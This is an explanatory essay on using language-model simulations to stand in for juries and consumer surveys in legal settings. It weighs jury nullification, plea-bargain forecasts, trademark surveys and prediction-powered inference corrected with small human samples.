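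A more informative test would compare many simulated groups with many real ones. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this for foreign-policy decisions, using an earlier experiment in which 771 groups of people discussed invented crises. GPT-4o played every member of each group. Changing a fact in the scenario moved simulated and real groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. In two of the three scenarios, however, the simulated members' final answers were closer together than the real members', so the familiar loss of disagreement persisted after discussion. Nobody seems to have run a test on this scale with jury verdicts.

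### What a jury is for besides accuracy

Even if simulated juries reached the same verdicts as human ones, many scholars would object to them, because a jury does more than find facts.

Jurors take part in government and can check it. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, pointed to *jury nullification*, in which jurors acquit someone despite sufficient evidence because they think the case should never have been a criminal one. She doubts that a model would treat this as an option. She also said that real jurors don't talk like lawyers laying out arguments. They remember how they made decisions at 15, and she wants them to do that.

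Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a different reason for keeping human jurors. They argue that those who judge should be people who could themselves be judged. A juror who convicts a neighbor lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is a form of self-government. They do not claim that juries arose for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

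This argument holds even if machines judge better. Brennan-Marquez returned to it in 2023 and linked it to mercy, which in his view a humane legal system needs and no machine can provide, even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. For example, if judges should live under the law because it keeps them careful, officials could test a machine directly for carelessness. The reply is fair, but it works less well as an answer to the argument from taking part in government, because if the value lies in citizens doing the judging, a machine can't do it for them.

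A lawyer's private preview threatens none of this directly. The same people still sit on the jury, they can still refuse to convict, and the law they apply still binds them. A preview might even extend the jury's influence. If it showed a prosecutor that ordinary people would find a charge absurd, she might drop it, and the community would have checked an official without a trial. But the simulation would have to reproduce people's readiness to nullify, which current models lack if Jain is right. A preview that fails to predict nullification would make weak prosecutions look safer than they are.

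### Cases that end on a forecast

The usual reply to worries about the jury is that few disputes reach one. Roughly one federal criminal defendant in fifty goes to trial. Kennedy made this point about his own experiment, saying that for most defendants the alternative to an AI trial is a plea bargain. Lynn goes further and suggests that AI might do more good by helping parties avoid trial through pleas and settlements.

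The reply is right about the numbers, but it overlooks how juries affect the cases they never hear. Parties bargain based on what they think a jury would do. In a hypothetical case, a defendant faces ten years if convicted, and real juries would convict 60% of the time, so his average sentence at trial would be six years. A simulated panel that reproduces little of the public's disagreement forecasts a 90% chance of conviction, or nine years on average. He accepts an offer of eight, two years more than the average outcome at trial. He might have taken a plea anyway, so the simulation may not have displaced a jury trial, but the bargain no longer reflects the public's actual views.

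The error can also go the other way. If Kennedy's real client had relied on three chatbots' unanimous vote to acquit, he might have refused a good plea offer.

Replacement of this kind is the most likely of the three, because it needs no new law or court approval. A lawyer runs a simulated panel, shows the client the percentage and recommends a deal. If this became routine, fewer cases would go to trial, leaving fewer human verdicts to check the simulators against as more people came to depend on them.

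Some scholars want judges to end trademark cases more often. *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* (Tushnet, 2026) records a discussion of this at an August conference. Most federal courts treat the likelihood that shoppers will confuse two brands as a question of fact. Andrew Michaels set out reasons to treat it as a question of law, which would let judges decide more cases without a trial. That could protect people who parody famous brands from being worn down by litigation. It would also move a question about the public from jurors to a judge, who might then want to consult a simulation of the public.

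Federal judges already have a human alternative to simulation, the *advisory jury*, whose verdict does not bind them. One speaker noted that courts often use advisory juries in patent cases when the question is whether an invention was obvious. An advisory jury costs more than a simulated panel, but the judge hears from members of the public and the lawyers can address them.

### Surveys as evidence

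Courts already use evidence about what the public thinks in trademark and false advertising cases. The Lanham Act, the federal law covering both, lets companies sue over brands that confuse shoppers and advertisements that mislead them, and both sides often hire experts to survey consumers. Brattle's *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (2023) explains that surveys can help show whether a literally true statement misleads people and whether a false one matters to them.

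Survey results can be decisive. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed Booking.com to protect its name as a trademark after a survey in which 74.8% of respondents took it for a brand. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the Court relied too heavily on that survey, according to *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law*.

Judges are often skeptical of these surveys, though, even when real people answer them. Jack Daniel's won its 2018 trial against the maker of a dog toy that mimicked its bottle, partly on a survey that found 29% of people confused. *Jack Daniel's Remand, Part I* (Keyes, 2025) reports that the same trial court gave that survey "little weight" after the Supreme Court sent the case back. About a third of court decisions on consumer surveys since 2022 have criticized or excluded them, according to the law firm Dorsey's count in TheTMCA's *Dorsey Takes London*. Dorsey sells a service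 based on such decisions, so it benefits from making the risk look large. In July 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania excluded a survey expert's work in a false-advertising suit against Under Armour (Tushnet, 2026, *Under Armour defeats Lanham Act claim, must continue to fight tortious interference*).

Some of the skepticism about surveys is deserved. In *WIPIP, BU Panel 1*, Tushnet (2026) recalls an antacid case in which interviewers asked people three times what they thought of aluminum as an ingredient, until 45% said it was bad for them. At the same meeting, Jake Linford warned that surveys include too few poorer and less educated consumers and rarely correct for it. Glynn Lunney suggested that judges like surveys that agree with them.

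No published ruling appears to have admitted or excluded a simulated survey, perhaps because nobody has offered one. *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* (Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri, 2026) recommends using simulation to plan a human survey, not as evidence. Simulation could help find ambiguous questions or show how much the results depend on the survey's structure. Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri are consultants at the Brattle Group, which conducts surveys for lawsuits. The International Trademark Association's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* reports no trademark office with a fully integrated AI system for judging confusion.

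OpenAI itself relied on human respondents when it tried to register CHATGPT as a trademark. Sterne Kessler's *Chat GPT and 2(e)* reports that the company offered consumer survey evidence to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which in March 2026 still found the name merely descriptive. Marks IP Law's *CHATGPT Merely Descriptive of Chatbot Software* describes a survey of 213 software developers in the case. The surveyor taught them the difference between a common name, such as gasoline, and a brand, such as Exxon. The developers then took a short test and sorted a list of terms that included "GPT".

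Courts' treatment of other expert work that uses AI is the closest guide to how they would treat a simulated survey. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that experts who can't explain how a tool reached its output risk exclusion under the ordinary evidence rules. An expert can describe the prompts behind a simulated survey, but would struggle to explain why the model gave its answers.

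Simulation could displace surveys even before any judge rules on it, because companies would use simulated pilots to decide which surveys to run. Suppose a pilot estimates that 8% of shoppers misunderstand a competitor's label, when the true figure is 20%. The company drops the survey, and no court sees evidence from real shoppers. Simulation could also lead to more surveys, since a cheap pilot might encourage a company to pay for one it would otherwise have thought too risky. Which effect is larger depends on how often the pilots are wrong.

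One test suggests that simulated consumers would be wrong fairly often. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff compared them with a nationally representative survey and found average errors of 19.8 points. The simulated consumers greatly overstated purchases of well-known brands. Morris and Leff's firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. If the pattern holds, though, simulated consumers would probably favor the owners of famous trademarks, who are already the better-funded parties.

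Companies are nevertheless working on the method. Two Colgate-Palmolive employees co-wrote *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). Models give unrealistic spreads of ratings when asked directly for a number, so the researchers had each simulated shopper answer in words, then converted each answer to a rating by comparing it with reference statements.

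### Checking a simulator against the people it would replace

The main objection to replacing surveys with a simulator is circularity. People trust a simulator when its answers match human answers, so checking its answer to a new question requires the human answers it was supposed to make unnecessary.

Defenders can reply that a tool that has passed on a range of questions may be good enough for a similar one, just as nobody recalibrates a thermometer for every reading. The dispute is then about what counts as similar, and Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why this is hard to settle. Model answers can safely replace human ones only if the model was not trained on the questions and its errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing.

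The second condition can fail even when the model is usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model was correct 90% of the time, but using its answers in a standard analysis gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, with 95% intervals that contained the truth only about 40% of the time. In a trademark case, a model that is slightly too likely to report a connection whenever a famous brand appears could create the confusion the survey is meant to measure. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a researcher who could rule out such a bias would no longer need the simulation.

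A researcher can partly get around the problem by listing every question of interest in advance, putting a random selection of them to real people, and using the model's accuracy on that selection to estimate its accuracy on the rest. A regulator with 300 standard label claims to assess could do this, but a litigant could not, because a lawsuit is not a random draw from any such list.

Very small surveys can also be more accurate than models. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with human answers about values. More than 60% of the time, asking only two real people gave a better estimate than the models did.

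### Correcting a simulation with a small survey

Statisticians have a method that uses both sources, called *prediction-powered inference*. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces its logic to survey statistics of the 1980s and 1990s. The researcher simulates answers for a large sample, surveys a small sample of real people, and has the model predict the answers of those same people. The estimate is

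model's average (large sample) + [people's average − model's average (small sample)]

In an invented example, a company wants to know what share of shoppers think a juice labeled "made from natural fruit" contains no artificial flavors. A model predicts 62% for 10,000 simulated shoppers. Among 200 real shoppers, 51% hold this belief, but the model predicted 60% for the same 200. Since the model overestimated by 9 points, the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

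*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because both of the model's averages estimate the same quantity, so the model's bias appears in both and cancels. This requires the 200 shoppers and the 10,000 profiles to come from the same population.

Rearranging the sum makes the model's contribution clearer:

51% + (62% − 60%) = 53%

The estimate starts from the human survey. The model adds only 2 points, because its predictions suggest that the 200 people happened to be slightly less trusting of labels than shoppers in general. It would add the same 2 points if all its predictions were 30 points too high.

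Whether the adjustment helps depends on how well the model predicts individuals. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, give the formula for the corrected estimate's variance, which is the variance of the model's answers divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the human-minus-model gap divided by 200. For the juice example, it gives these results:

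| Method | Share of the 200 people whose answers the model predicts | 95% margin of error | Number of people the estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | not used | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Survey with full correction | 60% | ±8.7 points | 126 |
| Survey with full correction | 75% | ±6.9 points | 203 |
| Survey with full correction | 90% | ±4.3 points | 517 |

The model has to be right about roughly three people in four to break even. Below that accuracy, the researcher has paid for 200 people but gets the value of fewer.

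The remedy is to count only part of the model's adjustment, with a weight chosen from the human data. At a weight of one quarter, the juice estimate becomes 51.5%. In a large sample, a model with a well-chosen weight can hardly make the estimate worse, but it improves it only a little. Krsteski and colleagues tried this correction on three survey questions with 100 people each. Simulation alone missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method, and the tuned correction cut this to about 5% or less. Almost all of the precision came from the people. The full adjustment made the estimates less precise than the survey alone, and the tuned one improved precision by at most 14%. Hullman and colleagues report a similar result from a much larger study, in which 100,000 simulated decisions added to 10,000 human ones were worth at most 1,275 more people.

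Zhu and colleagues found even less benefit in their foreign-policy experiments. With a quarter of the human data, the average error was 0.086 using that data alone, 0.085 with the tuned correction and 0.100 with the full correction.

A 14% gain would let a survey expert who needs 400 people survey about 350. Saving about 50 people hardly justifies giving the other side's lawyer a language model to attack at trial, so the combined method is unlikely to shrink litigation surveys much until models predict individuals better.

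Using simulation to repair a lopsided survey, such as one with too few of the poorer shoppers Linford worries about, may make its estimates less accurate. Zhu and colleagues drew human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people and used simulation to adjust for the missing ones. The adjustment reduced the error in 41% of 120,000 trials, but on average it made the estimates worse.

### Where there is no survey to replace

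Simulation is most likely to substitute for public opinion where no one would have surveyed the public. Tushnet observes that in many areas of law, including threats and employers' statements to workers, courts want to know how an audience understands a message, but they regularly use surveys only in Lanham Act cases. Competitors suing under that Act can win by using surveys to show that a substantial minority of shoppers was deceived, while consumers suing under other laws have trouble using surveys in the same way. Tushnet illustrates this difference with a September 2026 ruling in a suit against the pasta maker Barilla.

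Arbel suggests that regulators could also use simulated consumers to decide whether a new study is worth commissioning. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its policy on "made in the USA" claims in 2020, he writes, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old. Agencies have a further incentive to use simulations because federal law requires them to get approval, after a 60-day comment period, before they collect information from ten or more people. This requirement presumably doesn't apply to simulated people.

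This is a sensible use if the agency treats a surprising result as a reason to run a survey. A reassuring result is riskier, because if the simulated consumers gave the same answers as the respondents of 25 years ago, the agency could not tell whether opinion had stayed the same or the model had learned the old survey from its training data. A survey of about 200 real respondents would answer the question to within 7 percentage points.
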